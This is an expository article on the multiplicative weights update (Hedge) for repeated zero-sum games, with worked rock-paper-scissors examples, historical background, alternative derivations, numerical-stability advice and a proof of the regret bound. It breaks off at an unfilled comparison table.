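# The Multiplicative Weights Update in Repeated Zero-Sum Games: Its Regret Bound and Its Use as a Baseline

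## Repeated zero-sum games, regret, and the origin of the algorithm

The multiplicative weights update (MWU), or Hedge, is a rule for choosing repeatedly from the same list of options. The player keeps a weight on every option, picks at random in proportion to the weights, and after each round shrinks the weights of the options that did badly. Game theorists and computer scientists use it to play repeated games and to find approximate equilibria of two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's loss is the other side's gain. After $T$ rounds, the player's average loss exceeds that of the best single option by at most an amount of order $\sqrt{\ln N / T}$, where $N$ is the number of options. This bound grows slowly with $N$, although people often wrongly describe it as independent of $N$. For the same accuracy, a player with a million options needs about twice as many rounds as a player with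 a thousand.

### The game

A zero-sum matrix game is a table of losses. The row player has $m$ pure strategies, one for each row, and the column player has $n$, one for each column. Both choose at the same moment, and the entry $M(i,j)$ where row $i$ meets column $j$ is what the row player loses and the column player gains. Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, keep every loss between 0 and 1, which is harmless because rescaling the whole table leaves the players' preferences as they were. Their table for rock-paper-scissors counts a tie as half a loss:

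| Row player's choice | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Paper | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Scissors | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

A player may also randomise. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies, and if the row player uses $P$ and the column player uses $Q$, the row player's expected loss is

$$M(P,Q)=\sum_{i}\sum_{j}P(i)\,M(i,j)\,Q(j).$$

Suppose the row player plays Rock half the time and Paper and Scissors a quarter of the time each. The player's average loss is $\tfrac12\cdot 1+\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac14\cdot 0=0.625$ against Paper, 0.5 against Rock, and 0.375 against Scissors.

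The reason to randomise shows up when one player has to move first. If the row player must announce a pure strategy in rock-paper-scissors, the column player picks the winning reply and the row player loses 1. If the column player must announce, the row player loses 0. Moving second is worth everything. Mixed strategies remove the advantage altogether, and not only in this game. John von Neumann's minmax theorem of 1928 holds for every finite matrix:

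$$\min_P\max_Q M(P,Q)=\max_Q\min_P M(P,Q)=v.$$

On the left, the row player commits first and the column player replies; on the right, the order is reversed. The number $v$ is the value of the game. The row player has a mixed strategy $P^*$ that keeps the expected loss at $v$ or below whatever the column player does, and the column player has a $Q^*$ that keeps it at $v$ or above whatever the row player does. In rock-paper-scissors, both strategies play each move with probability $1/3$, and $v=1/2$. Low-regret play gives a short proof of the theorem. Von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 book showed that in most games a player who always makes the same pure choice is at a disadvantage, as Dantzig (1956) recounts in *Constructive Proof of the Min-Max Theorem*.

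The pair $(P^*,Q^*)$ is an equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by deviating alone. Algorithms that work by repetition usually get near an equilibrium without landing on one, so one needs a measure of how near. Exploitability adds up what each player could gain by switching to a best response while the other stays put. The loss $M(P,Q)$ appears once with each sign and cancels, which leaves

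$$\text{exploitability}(P,Q)=\max_{Q'}M(P,Q')-\min_{P'}M(P',Q).$$

Exploitability is zero exactly at equilibrium. When it is at most $\varepsilon$, neither player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating, and the pair is an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium. For example, when the Rock-lover from above plays a uniform opponent, every row loses 1/2, so the row player has nothing to gain by deviating. The column player, however, could switch to Paper and collect 0.625 instead of 0.5, so exploitability is 0.125. The Rock-lover's expected loss here equals the value of the game, so the losses alone would not reveal this weakness. Exploitability is also convenient in practice because computing it requires only the matrix and the two strategies, not $v$.

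### Repeated play and regret

Now let the two players meet $T$ times over the same matrix. In round $t$:

1. The row player chooses a mixed strategy $P_t$ and the column player chooses $Q_t$.
2. The row player sees the expected loss $M(i,Q_t)$ of every row $i$, and the column player sees $M(P_t,j)$ for every column $j$.
3. The row player suffers the expected loss $M(P_t,Q_t)$, which is the column player's gain.

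The second step is full-information feedback, in which the row player learns the loss of every strategy. If the opponent mixes Rock and Paper equally, the row player learns that Rock would have lost 0.75, Paper 0.25 and Scissors 0.5, whichever it favoured. This is a demanding assumption in a card game, but a natural one when a single program runs both sides and can multiply the loss matrix by the opponent's mixed strategy. *Gambling in a rigged casino*, by Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, studies the harder case of bandit feedback, named after slot machines, in which the player sees only the loss of the strategy it played.

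Freund and Schapire make the learner's task even harder by letting the opponent see $P_t$ before choosing $Q_t$, and their guarantee still holds.

What should count as playing well? The usual yardstick is regret, the player's total expected loss minus the total loss of the best single strategy in hindsight:

$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}M(P_t,Q_t)-\min_{i}\sum_{t=1}^{T}M(i,Q_t).$$

The minimum runs over pure strategies only, and allowing mixed ones would change nothing, because the loss of a mix is an average of the losses of its parts and cannot fall below the smallest of them. Here are three rounds of rock-paper-scissors in which the row player leans more and more towards Paper:

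| Round | Row player's mix (Rock, Paper, Scissors) | Opponent plays | Row player's expected loss | Rock would lose | Paper would lose | Scissors would lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | Rock | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | Rock | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/5, 3/5, 1/5 | Paper | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total | | | 1.375 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |

Paper was the best single strategy, so the regret is $1.375-0.5=0.875$, or about 0.29 a round.

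Regret compares the learner with the best single strategy, not with the best reply in each round (Paper, Paper, Scissors in the example, for a total loss of zero), because no learner can keep up with the best replies. If the opponent picks each move uniformly at random, any learner loses half a point a round in expectation while the best replies lose nothing, so the expected gap grows by half a point every round. The best single strategy beats half a point a round only by luck, by a total of order $\sqrt T$, and a learner has some hope of staying within that distance.

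The comparison with a fixed strategy also gives a useful guarantee in a zero-sum game. The minmax strategy $P^*$ loses at most $v$ per round against any opponent, and the best pure strategy in hindsight does at least as well as $P^*$. A player's average loss is therefore at most $v+R_T/T$, even if the player does not know $P^*$.

An algorithm is "no-regret" if $R_T/T$ falls to zero or below as $T$ grows, whatever the opponent does. Its total regret may still keep rising, but more slowly than the number of rounds. Economists also call such algorithms Hannan-consistent. *A General Class of Adaptive Strategies* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 1999) defines this as a guarantee that the long-run average payoff is as high as that of the best reply to the opponent's overall frequencies of play.

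The row player must randomise to meet this standard. In rock-paper-scissors, a row player whose pure strategy the opponent can predict each round loses 1 every round. Each column of the table averages 1/2, so some fixed strategy loses at most $T/2$ over the same rounds, and regret is at least $T/2$.

Regret is measured against the opponent's actual moves, so it does not account for how the opponent would have responded to different play. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which is not zero-sum, constant defection has no regret against an opponent who copies the player's last move, though steady cooperation would have earned far more. This matters less in a zero-sum game, because the upper bound of $v+R_T/T$ also holds against opponents who react to the player's moves.

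### Why learn when one could compute

In classical theory, a player of a zero-sum game finds a minmax strategy by linear programming and plays it. Freund and Schapire list three problems with this approach: the player may not know the game matrix, the matrix may be too large for the linear program to be solved, and the opponent may not be perfectly adversarial, in which case another strategy could win more. They call it hopeless to overcome these problems in a single game, but a learner can make progress on all three when the game is repeated.

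MWU handles an unknown game matrix most cleanly because the learner needs only the losses revealed in each round. Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting*, the journal article that introduced Hedge in full, add that the guarantee holds for a learner who knows nothing about the game, even against an opponent who knows both the game and the learner's algorithm.

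The algorithm is only partly suited to games with many strategies. The number of rounds it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of strategies, but the player still has to store one weight per strategy and update every weight in each round.

Against an opponent who always plays Rock, a uniform player keeps losing 1/2 a round on average, whereas a no-regret player must shift towards Paper and bring its average loss down towards zero. But the no-regret guarantee helps only against weaknesses that some fixed strategy can exploit. If the opponent cycles through Rock, Paper, Scissors in order, every fixed strategy loses 1/2 a round on average, so a player can have no regret and still only draw, even though someone who noticed the pattern could win every round.

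### Where the rule came from

The oldest algorithm related to MWU is fictitious play, which George W. Brown proposed in a 1949 report for the RAND Corporation and published in 1951. In each round, each player picks the pure strategy that would have done best against all of the opponent's past moves. Robinson (1951) proved in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game* that this solves any zero-sum matrix game in the limit. The frequencies of each player's past moves form an average strategy. The payoff of the best reply to one player's average strategy is an upper bound on the game's value $v$, and the payoff of the best reply to the other's is a lower bound. Robinson showed that both bounds converge to $v$. The gap between them is now called the exploitability of the pair of average strategies.

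Robinson's proof is an induction that removes one row or column at a time. Unrolling the induction gives a bound on the number of rounds that grows like $(1/\varepsilon)^{m+n-2}$, which is $(1/\varepsilon)^4$ for rock-paper-scissors. MWU needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, times the logarithm of the number of strategies. In *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, Berger points out that textbooks now describe a process that differs slightly from Brown's in the order of belief updating. Robinson's proof covers both simultaneous and alternating updates, and the alternating version seemed to converge faster in her numerical examples.

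Fictitious play is deterministic apart from ties, so an opponent who knows the rule can predict its moves and make its regret large. James Hannan (1957) fixed this by smoothing fictitious play so that its user's average regret vanishes against any opponent. Blackwell (1956), in *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs*, took a different route. He studied when a player can steer the running average of a vector of payoffs into a given set whatever the opponent does. If the vector lists the player's regret for each pure strategy, and the set is the region where none of them is positive, his result gives a no-regret strategy. In *A Conversation with James Hannan*, Gilliland and Ramamoorthi (2010) suggest that Hannan's cryptic style and notation explain why few people noticed his work, and they count at least two papers from the early 1990s in which a Hannan strategy appears unrecognised.

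The multiplicative form took shape in machine learning. Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth, in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (1994), considered a learner who must make a run of yes-or-no predictions with the help of a pool of predictors, one of which is probably good, though the learner does not know which. The learner takes a weighted vote and cuts the weight of every predictor that was wrong. In the version that Arora, Hazan and Kale (2012) present in their survey *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, each cut multiplies the weight by $1-\eta$, where the learning rate $\eta$ is at most 1/2. If the best of $N$ predictors makes $k$ mistakes, the vote makes at most

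$$2(1+\eta)k+\frac{2\ln N}{\eta}.$$

The bound already contains the logarithm. It also has a factor of 2 in front of $k$, which no deterministic rule can remove. A learner can remove it by picking a prediction at random, with probability proportional to the weight behind it.

Freund and Schapire extended the voting approach to Hedge, first at a conference in 1995 and then in the 1997 article. They motivate it with a gambler who has lost too much on horses and splits each race's stake among friends according to how well they are doing, hoping to end the season nearly as rich as if the luckiest friend had placed every bet. They allowed any losses between 0 and 1, where Littlestone and Warmuth had counted mistakes, and proved that the gambler's regret (which they call net loss) is at most of order $\sqrt{T\ln N}$.

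Each friend in this story can be replaced by a row of a matrix, as Freund and Schapire did in their 1996 paper. In *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (1999), they reworked the analysis with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. In the 1996 paper, they credit the economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine with independently proposing an equivalent algorithm in 1995. Michael Grigoriadis and Leonid Khachiyan reached the same rule by starting from Brown's fictitious play and developing a randomised variant that gives better strategies more weight instead of always choosing the best one.

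By the time Arora and colleagues wrote their survey, the update had been rediscovered many times. They trace it through the AdaBoost algorithm in machine learning, fast approximate methods for linear programs, computational geometry, and a proof in complexity theory, and argue that algorithms courses should teach it alongside divide and conquer. Some versions multiply a weight by $1-\eta\ell$, where $\ell$ is the loss, while Hedge multiplies it by $e^{-\eta\ell}$, so their bounds differ slightly.

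## The update rule, step by step

To run MWU, the row player needs a learning rate $\eta>0$ and, after each round, the loss that every row would have brought. Write $\ell_t(i)=M(i,Q_t)$ for the loss of row $i$ in round $t$. The player then repeats a short loop:

1. Before the first round, give each of the $m$ rows the weight $w_1(i)=1$.
2. In round $t$, divide each weight by the sum of all the weights. The result is the mixed strategy $P_t(i)=w_t(i)/\sum_k w_t(k)$.
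3. Play $P_t$ and observe the loss $\ell_t(i)$ of every row.
4. Multiply each weight by an exponential of its loss: $w_{t+1}(i)=w_t(i)\,e^{-\eta\,\ell_t(i)}$.
5. Go back to step 2 with the new weights.

A row with zero loss keeps its weight, and a row with a loss of 1 has its weight multiplied by $e^{-\eta}$. The column player follows the same steps using gains, multiplying the weight of column $j$ by $e^{+\eta M(P_t,j)}$.

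The mixed strategy depends only on the ratios between weights. If every row loses an extra 0.2 in some round, all the weights shrink by the same extra factor and the strategy stays the same. Doubling every loss, however, has the same effect as doubling $\eta$, so a learning rate means little without the scale of the losses, which here is 0 to 1.

### Ten rounds against Rock

Suppose the opponent plays Rock in every round and $\eta=0.5$. Rock ties and has a loss of 0.5, Paper wins and has a loss of 0, and Scissors is beaten and has a loss of 1. So in each round the player multiplies Rock's weight by $e^{-0.25}\approx0.779$, Paper's by 1 and Scissors' by $e^{-0.5}\approx0.607$.

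In round 1 the three weights are equal, each move has probability 1/3, and the expected loss is 0.5. After the update the weights are 0.779, 1 and 0.607, which add up to 2.385. Dividing by that sum gives the mixed strategy for round 2:

$$\text{Rock: }\frac{0.779}{2.385}\approx0.33,\qquad \text{Paper: }\frac{1}{2.385}\approx0.42,\qquad \text{Scissors: }\frac{0.607}{2.385}\approx0.25.$$

The expected loss in round 2 is then about $0.5\cdot0.33+0.25\approx0.42$. Repeating the same two operations gives the rest:

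| Rounds played | Weight of Rock | Weight of Paper | Weight of Scissors | Sum | P(Rock) | P(Paper) | P(Scissors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.779 | 1 | 0.607 | 2.385 | 0.326 | 0.419 | 0.254 |
| 2 | 0.607 | 1 | 0.368 | 1.974 | 0.307 | 0.506 | 0.186 |
| 3 | 0.472 | 1 | 0.223 | 1.695 | 0.279 | 0.590 | 0.132 |
| 4 | 0.368 | 1 | 0.135 | 1.503 | 0.245 | 0.665 | 0.090 |
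| 5 | 0.287 | 1 | 0.082 | 1.369 | 0.209 | 0.731 | 0.060 |
| 6 | 0.223 | 1 | 0.050 | 1.273 | 0.175 | 0.786 | 0.039 |
| 7 | 0.174 | 1 | 0.030 | 1.204 | 0.144 | 0.831 | 0.025 |
| 8 | 0.135 | 1 | 0.018 | 1.154 | 0.117 | 0.867 | 0.016 |
| 9 | 0.105 | 1 | 0.011 | 1.117 | 0.094 | 0.896 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.082 | 1 | 0.007 | 1.089 | 0.075 | 0.918 | 0.006 |

Paper's weight stays at 1, but its probability rises to 0.92 because the total weight shrinks towards 1. Over the ten rounds, the player's expected loss is about 2.26, compared with 5 for a uniform player. Always playing Paper would have lost nothing, so the regret is also about 2.26, and two thirds of it comes from the first four rounds.

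### The closed form, and two other ways to write the factor

Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so one can skip the loop and write the mixed strategy directly in terms of the cumulative loss $L_t(i)=\ell_1(i)+\dots+\ell_t(i)$:

$$P_{t+1}(i)=\frac{e^{-\eta L_t(i)}}{\sum_k e^{-\eta L_t(k)}}.$$

After ten rounds against Rock the cumulative losses are 5, 0 and 10, and the formula gives the last row of the table in one step. It also shows that plain MWU weighs old and recent losses equally. Suppose the opponent now switches to Scissors for good. Rock wins every round from here on, but the player needs five rounds before Rock draws level with Paper, since Paper starts with a lead of 5 and gives up 1 point a round. (Optimistic MWU alters the exponent by counting the latest loss vector twice.)

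Freund and Schapire (1996) multiply each weight by $\beta^{\ell_t(i)}$, with $\beta$ below 1. This is the same rule with $\beta=e^{-\eta}$, so $\eta=0.5$ corresponds to $\beta\approx0.607$, and a $\beta$ close to 1 means a small learning rate.

The survey by Arora and colleagues uses a closely related rule with the linear factor $1-\eta\,\ell_t(i)$. For equal $\eta$, this factor is never larger than the exponential one, so it reduces each weight at least as much. Against Rock with $\eta=0.5$, one round of the linear rule gives Rock probability 0.333, Paper 0.444 and Scissors 0.222. After ten rounds, Paper has probability 0.946, compared with 0.918 under the exponential rule. At $\eta=0.01$, a loss of 1 multiplies a weight by 0.9900 to four decimals under either rule, so the choice hardly matters.

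Under the linear rule, a row's weight depends on its individual losses, not just on the cumulative loss. At $\eta=0.5$, a row that loses 1 in one round and 0 in the next ends with weight 0.5, while a row that loses 0.5 twice ends with $0.75^2\approx0.56$. Under the exponential rule, both end with the same weight. The linear rule also needs a cap on the learning rate, which is 1/2 in the survey, because with $\eta=1$ a single loss of 1 would set a weight to zero permanently.

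The two rules' guarantees also differ in their error terms, though both terms are proportional to $\eta$. The linear rule's term depends on the losses of the fixed strategy used for comparison, while Hedge's depends on the losses under the learner's own mix. The linear bound is therefore stronger in some settings, and Arora and colleagues use it to quickly find approximate solutions to certain linear programs. Either rule works for playing a matrix game.

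### What goes wrong when one copies the best strategy so far

Fictitious play uses no weights. It plays the row with the smallest cumulative loss, a rule known in online learning as follow-the-leader. MWU approaches this rule as $\eta$ goes to infinity, because the exponential weighting drives the probability of every row except the leader to zero.

A short sequence of losses defeats it. De Rooij, van Erven and colleagues (2014), in *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must*, take two strategies whose losses are (1/2, 0) in the first round and then alternate between (0, 1) and (1, 0):

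| Round | Loss of A | Loss of B | Leader before the round | Follower's loss | Totals afterwards (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | tie | 0.25 | 0.5, 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | B | 1 | 0.5, 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | A | 1 | 1.5, 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | B | 1 | 1.5, 2 |

The leader loses in every round from the second on. After 1,000 rounds the follower has lost 999.25, while A has lost 499.5 and B 500, so the regret is about 500. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, gives a similar example in which the follower picks a number between −1 and 1. The follower loses 1 in every round after the first, while a learner who always picked 0 would have lost nothing.

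A milder version occurs in rock-paper-scissors when the opponent cycles through Rock, Scissors, Paper. The follower starts with a uniform mix and loses 0.5, then plays Paper against Scissors and Rock against Paper, losing 1 each time. It loses 2.5 per cycle, while any fixed move loses 1.5. A player using MWU with $\eta=0.5$ loses about 1.63 in the first cycle. After three rounds every move has the same total loss, so each later cycle gives the same results.

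In the alternating example, the leader is never ahead by more than half a point, yet the follower moves all of its probability each time the lead changes. MWU with $\eta=0.5$ gives the leader probability only $1/(1+e^{-0.25})\approx0.56$, so the player loses 0.56 a round instead of 1.

### The rule as a penalised version of follow-the-leader

One can derive MWU by asking for the mixed strategy with the smallest cumulative loss, as the follower does, and adding a penalty for concentrating on few rows:

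$$P_{t+1}=\arg\min_{P}\ \left\{\sum_i P(i)\,L_t(i)+\frac1\eta\sum_i P(i)\ln P(i)\right\}.$$

The second sum is the negative of the entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. This penalty is 0 for a pure strategy and lowest, at $-\ln m$, for the uniform mix. The factor $1/\eta$ sets the penalty's weight.

To solve the problem, attach a multiplier $\lambda$ to the constraint that the probabilities add up to 1, and set the derivative with respect to each $P(i)$ to zero:

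$$L_t(i)+\frac1\eta\bigl(\ln P(i)+1\bigr)=\lambda \quad\Longrightarrow\quad P(i)=e^{\eta\lambda-1}\,e^{-\eta L_t(i)}.$$

The first factor is the same for every row, and the constraint fixes it, which gives the closed form of MWU. The objective is strictly convex, so this is its only minimum. The slope of $x\ln x$ goes to minus infinity as $x$ approaches 0, so moving a little probability onto an unused row always lowers the objective. MWU therefore never gives a row zero probability.

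We can check this with the Rock example after ten rounds, when the cumulative losses are 5, 0 and 10 and $1/\eta=2$. The objective is 0 for pure Paper, about 2.80 for the uniform mix and about −0.17 for MWU's mix. MWU's mix has a cumulative loss of 0.44, but its entropy of 0.30, multiplied by $1/\eta$, lowers the objective by 0.61.

Follow-the-regularised-leader is the general method, in which any convex penalty can replace the entropy. *Lecture 02* (Lazarsfeld, 2025) teaches MWU this way because the direct proofs of its regret bound can feel opaque. It also shows how the penalty limits changes in the player's strategy. If no loss exceeds 1 in absolute value, the absolute changes in the row probabilities from one round to the next sum to at most $\eta$, compared with 2 when a follow-the-leader player switches rows.

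Some works write the penalty differently. *Optimizing the Preconditioner* (2026) uses the KL divergence from a starting distribution $\pi$, so a player with prior reasons to favour some rows can start from unequal weights. If $\pi$ is uniform, the KL divergence is the negative entropy plus the constant $\ln m$, so the minimiser is the same. *Bandit Convex Optimisation* (2024) subtracts the sum of the probabilities from the negative entropy, which also shifts the objective only by a constant.

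### The same rule as mirror descent

The penalised problem looks back over the whole history. One can also start from the current strategy and the latest losses alone:

$$P_{t+1}=\arg\min_{P}\ \left\{\sum_i P(i)\,\ell_t(i)+\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_t)\right\}.$$

Here the player wants a strategy that would have done well in the last round but stays close to $P_t$. The same calculation as before gives $P_{t+1}(i)\propto P_t(i)\,e^{-\eta\ell_t(i)}$, which is step 4 of the loop followed by step 2. This is online mirror descent with the KL divergence as its distance, and Orabona and the *Lectures on optimization* (2026) both derive the rule this way.

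With half the squared Euclidean distance in place of the KL divergence, mirror descent becomes ordinary gradient descent. The player subtracts $\eta\,\ell_t(i)$ from each probability and then moves to the nearest point that is a probability distribution. Against Rock with $\eta=0.5$, this gives (0.333, 0.583, 0.083) after one round and (0.25, 0.75, 0) after two, when the probability of Scissors is already zero. Gradient descent's guarantee is much worse than Hedge's when there are many strategies, although it looks quicker in this example. The *Lecture Notes* (2019) on optimisation for machine learning compare regret of order $\sqrt{NT}$ for gradient descent with $\sqrt{T\ln N}$ for Hedge, where $N$ is the number of strategies. The bounds differ because gradient descent's depends on the Euclidean length of the loss vector, which can reach $\sqrt N$ when losses are between 0 and 1, while Hedge's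 depends only on the largest single loss.

With a fixed learning rate and a uniform start, the mirror descent and follow-the-regularised-leader derivations produce identical strategies in every round. They differ if $\eta$ changes during play, as *The Many Faces of Exponential Weights in Online Learning* (2018) points out for the general case. Suppose a row loses 1 point in the first round, and $\eta$ then drops from 1 to 0.5. Under mirror descent, the row keeps the factor $e^{-1}\approx0.37$ from that round. Under follow-the-regularised-leader, the player applies the new rate to all past losses, so the factor becomes $e^{-0.5}\approx0.61$.

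MWU also has a Bayesian interpretation when $\eta=1$ and each loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a hypothesis gave to the latest observation. As de Rooij and colleagues note, the MWU probabilities are then the posterior probabilities of the hypotheses. With ordinary game losses, this interpretation does not apply and $\eta$ is a free choice.

### Small and large learning rates

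From the closed form, the ratio between two rows' probabilities is $e^{\eta d}$, where $d$ is the difference in their cumulative losses. Each time a row falls a further $\ln 2/\eta$ behind another, its probability halves relative to the other's. This gap is about 1.4 points at $\eta=0.5$ and about 69 at $\eta=0.01$.

The two examples above pull in opposite directions. The closed form gives the following regret after 1,000 rounds:

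| Learning rate | Opponent always plays Rock | Alternating losses (two strategies) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 109 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 13 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 62 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 123 |
| Follow-the-leader ($\eta\to\infty$) | 0.5 | 500 |

With a small $\eta$ the player is slow to act on a real difference between the rows, while with a large one it acts on differences that are about to reverse. In the alternating example, regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds for any fixed $\eta$, so a longer game needs a smaller $\eta$. The value that minimises the worst-case bound is of order $\sqrt{\ln m/T}$, which follows from the proof of that bound.

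Guarding against the worst case can increase regret on easier sequences. De Rooij and colleagues change only the start of the alternating sequence, to (1, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and so on. B now leads throughout, and follow-the-leader's regret is 1/2 for any length of game, while MWU with $\eta=0.5$ has a regret of about 55 after 1,000 rounds. They prove that, for losses between 0 and 1, follow-the-leader's regret is at most the number of times the lead changes. If the losses are independent draws and one strategy is better on average, the lead almost surely changes only finitely often. They also report that rates above the theoretically safe ones often do better in practice. A comparison that runs MWU only at its worst-case rate may therefore well understate how well it can perform.

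### The cost of one update

For a player with $m$ rows, one update takes $m$ exponentials and multiplications, one sum and $m$ divisions. Computing the losses usually takes more work. If the opponent plays a pure strategy, the player just reads the losses from one column of the matrix. If the opponent mixes, the player must average the columns, which takes $mn$ multiplications. In self-play on a game with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, computing both players' losses takes two million multiplications per round, while the weight updates add only a few thousand operations.

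The loop as written fails on a computer after enough rounds. The weights only shrink, and in standard double-precision arithmetic $e^{-x}$ rounds to zero once $x$ passes about 745. In a game where every row loses about 0.5 a round, with $\eta=0.5$, all the weights reach zero after just under 3,000 rounds, and step 2 then divides zero by zero. In single precision, which is common on graphics processors, this happens after about 400 rounds.

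Normalising the weights in every round prevents the division by zero, but a row whose probability has rounded to zero stays at zero under multiplication, even if the opponent changes and that row becomes the best one.

Implementations avoid both problems by storing the logarithm of each weight, $-\eta L_t(i)$, or simply the cumulative loss $L_t(i)$. These numbers change by addition and stay at a moderate size. To recover the probabilities, the program published by de Rooij and colleagues first subtracts the smallest cumulative loss from all the others:

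$$P_{t+1}(i)=\frac{e^{-\eta\,(L_t(i)-\min_k L_t(k))}}{\sum_j e^{-\eta\,(L_t(j)-\min_k L_t(k))}}.$$

The subtraction leaves the probabilities unchanged and gives the leading row weight 1, so the sum of the weights cannot round to zero. The weights of rows far behind may still round to zero, but their totals are stored, so these rows regain positive weight if the gap closes. Storing the totals also lets the player change $\eta$ between rounds and apply the new rate to the whole history.

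## The regret bound and its proof

Suppose every loss lies between 0 and 1, and the row player runs MWU with a fixed learning rate $\eta$ for $T$ rounds. Whatever the opponent does,

$$R_T\;\le\;\frac{\ln m}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

The term $(\ln m)/\eta$ accounts for the regret the player accumulates while moving its weight onto the best of $m$ rows, and $\eta T/8$ accounts for the regret from reacting to swings that later reverse. *Periodicity in Hedge-myopic system and an asymmetric NE-solving paradigm* (Guo, Mu and Yang, 2024) quotes the bound in this form from a standard textbook. The proof compares two estimates of the sum of all the weights.

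### The total weight, estimated from both sides

Let $W_t=\sum_i w_t(i)$ be the total weight before round $t$. Every weight starts at 1, so $W_1=m$. Let $L^*=\min_i L_T(i)$ be the total loss of the best single row.

The estimate from below is short. After $T$ rounds the best row has weight $e^{-\eta L^*}$. All weights are positive, so their sum is at least as large as this one weight, and taking logarithms gives

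$$\ln W_{T+1}\;\ge\;-\eta L^*.$$

This step ignores every row except the best one. It loses almost nothing if the best row already has nearly all the weight, and it loses the full $\ln m$ if all the rows end with equal weight.

For the estimate from above, look at what a single round does to the total:

$$\frac{W_{t+1}}{W_t}=\sum_i\frac{w_t(i)}{W_t}\,e^{-\eta\ell_t(i)}=\sum_i P_t(i)\,e^{-\eta\ell_t(i)}.$$

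The ratio is an average of the shrinking factors, taken with the player's own probabilities. So the total weight falls fast exactly when the player loses a lot. If every row had the same loss, the ratio would be $e^{-\eta M(P_t,Q_t)}$. When the losses differ, the ratio is larger, because the exponential curves upwards, and Hoeffding's lemma limits how much larger. For any random quantity $X$ between 0 and 1 and any number $s$,

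$$\ln \mathbb{E}\,e^{sX}\;\le\; s\,\mathbb{E}X+\frac{s^2}{8}.$$

To prove the lemma, let $\psi(s)$ be the left side. Then $\psi(0)=0$ and $\psi'(0)=\mathbb{E}X$. Differentiating twice shows that $\psi''(s)$ is the variance of $X$ when the probability of each outcome is multiplied by $e^{sX}$ and rescaled. The variance is at most the mean squared distance from $X$ to 1/2, because the mean squared distance to a fixed number is smallest at the mean. Since $X$ lies between 0 and 1, it is never more than 1/2 away from 1/2, so $\psi''(s)\le 1/4$ for every $s$. Taylor's theorem then gives $\psi(s)\le s\,\mathbb{E}X+s^2/8$.

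Now let $X$ be the loss of a row that the player draws from $P_t$, and set $s=-\eta$. (The rescaled probabilities at this value of $s$ are the player's next mixed strategy, $P_{t+1}$.) The lemma gives

$$\ln\frac{W_{t+1}}{W_t}\;\le\;-\eta\,M(P_t,Q_t)+\frac{\eta^2}{8}.$$

Adding this up over all $T$ rounds, starting from $\ln W_1=\ln m$, gives

$$\ln W_{T+1}\;\le\;\ln m-\eta\sum_{t=1}^{T}M(P_t,Q_t)+\frac{\eta^2T}{8}.$$

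The lower estimate cannot exceed the upper one, so

$$-\eta L^*\;\le\;\ln m-\eta\sum_{t=1}^{T}M(P_t,Q_t)+\frac{\eta^2T}{8}.$$

Dividing by $\eta$ and moving the player's loss to the left gives the bound. The proof assumes only that losses lie between 0 and 1, so the bound holds even if the opponent sees $P_t$ before choosing $Q_t$.

The ten rounds against Rock with $\eta=0.5$ show how much slack each step of the proof adds. The bound is $\ln 3/0.5+0.5\cdot10/8\approx2.82$, and the actual regret was 2.26, a gap of 0.56. About 0.17 of the gap comes from ignoring the final weights of Rock and Scissors. The other 0.39 comes from Hoeffding's lemma, which allows for a variance of 1/4 in every round, although the variance is much lower when the mix is mostly Paper.

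### Choosing the learning rate

Raising $\eta$ shrinks one term of the bound and grows the other, and the sum is smallest where the two are equal:

$$\eta=\sqrt{\frac{8\ln m}{T}}\qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad R_T\le\sqrt{\frac{T\ln m}{2}}.$$

With $m=1{,}000$ rows and $T=10{,}000$ rounds, $\ln m\approx6.91$, the best rate is $\eta\approx0.074$, and each of the bound's two terms is about 93. Regret is therefore at most about 186, or 0.019 per round. With a million rows, the bound rises to 263. The bound guarantees average regret of at most $\varepsilon$ after $\ln m/(2\varepsilon^2)$ rounds, which is about 34,500 for $\varepsilon=0.01$ and a thousand rows.

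Moderate errors in $\eta$ increase the bound only modestly. If the rate is too large or too small by a factor $c$, the bound grows by the factor $(c+1/c)/2$. A factor of two therefore raises the bound by 25%, and a factor of ten multiplies it by about five.

For each term in the bound, some opponent also makes MWU's regret about as large as that term. Over 1,000 rounds with $\eta=0.1$, the regret against constant Rock is 11, and $\ln3/\eta$ is also about 11. Against the alternating losses, the regret is 13, close to $\eta T/8=12.5$.

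### Why the constant differs from paper to paper

Sources give several formulas for the regret of MWU, and some of the differences are only a matter of units. If losses range over an interval of width $\delta$, Hoeffding's lemma gives $s^2\delta^2/8$ in place of $s^2/8$, and the tuned bound becomes $\delta\sqrt{T\ln m/2}$. Losses between −1 and 1 have width 2, so the bound is twice as large as for losses of width 1. The player's performance is the same on both scales, so a regret of 0.037 a round on the wider scale is the same as 0.019 on the narrower one.

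Other differences come from the proof or from the linear form of the update. The last column below uses the example of a thousand rows and ten thousand rounds.

| Where the bound appears | Losses | Tuned bound | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
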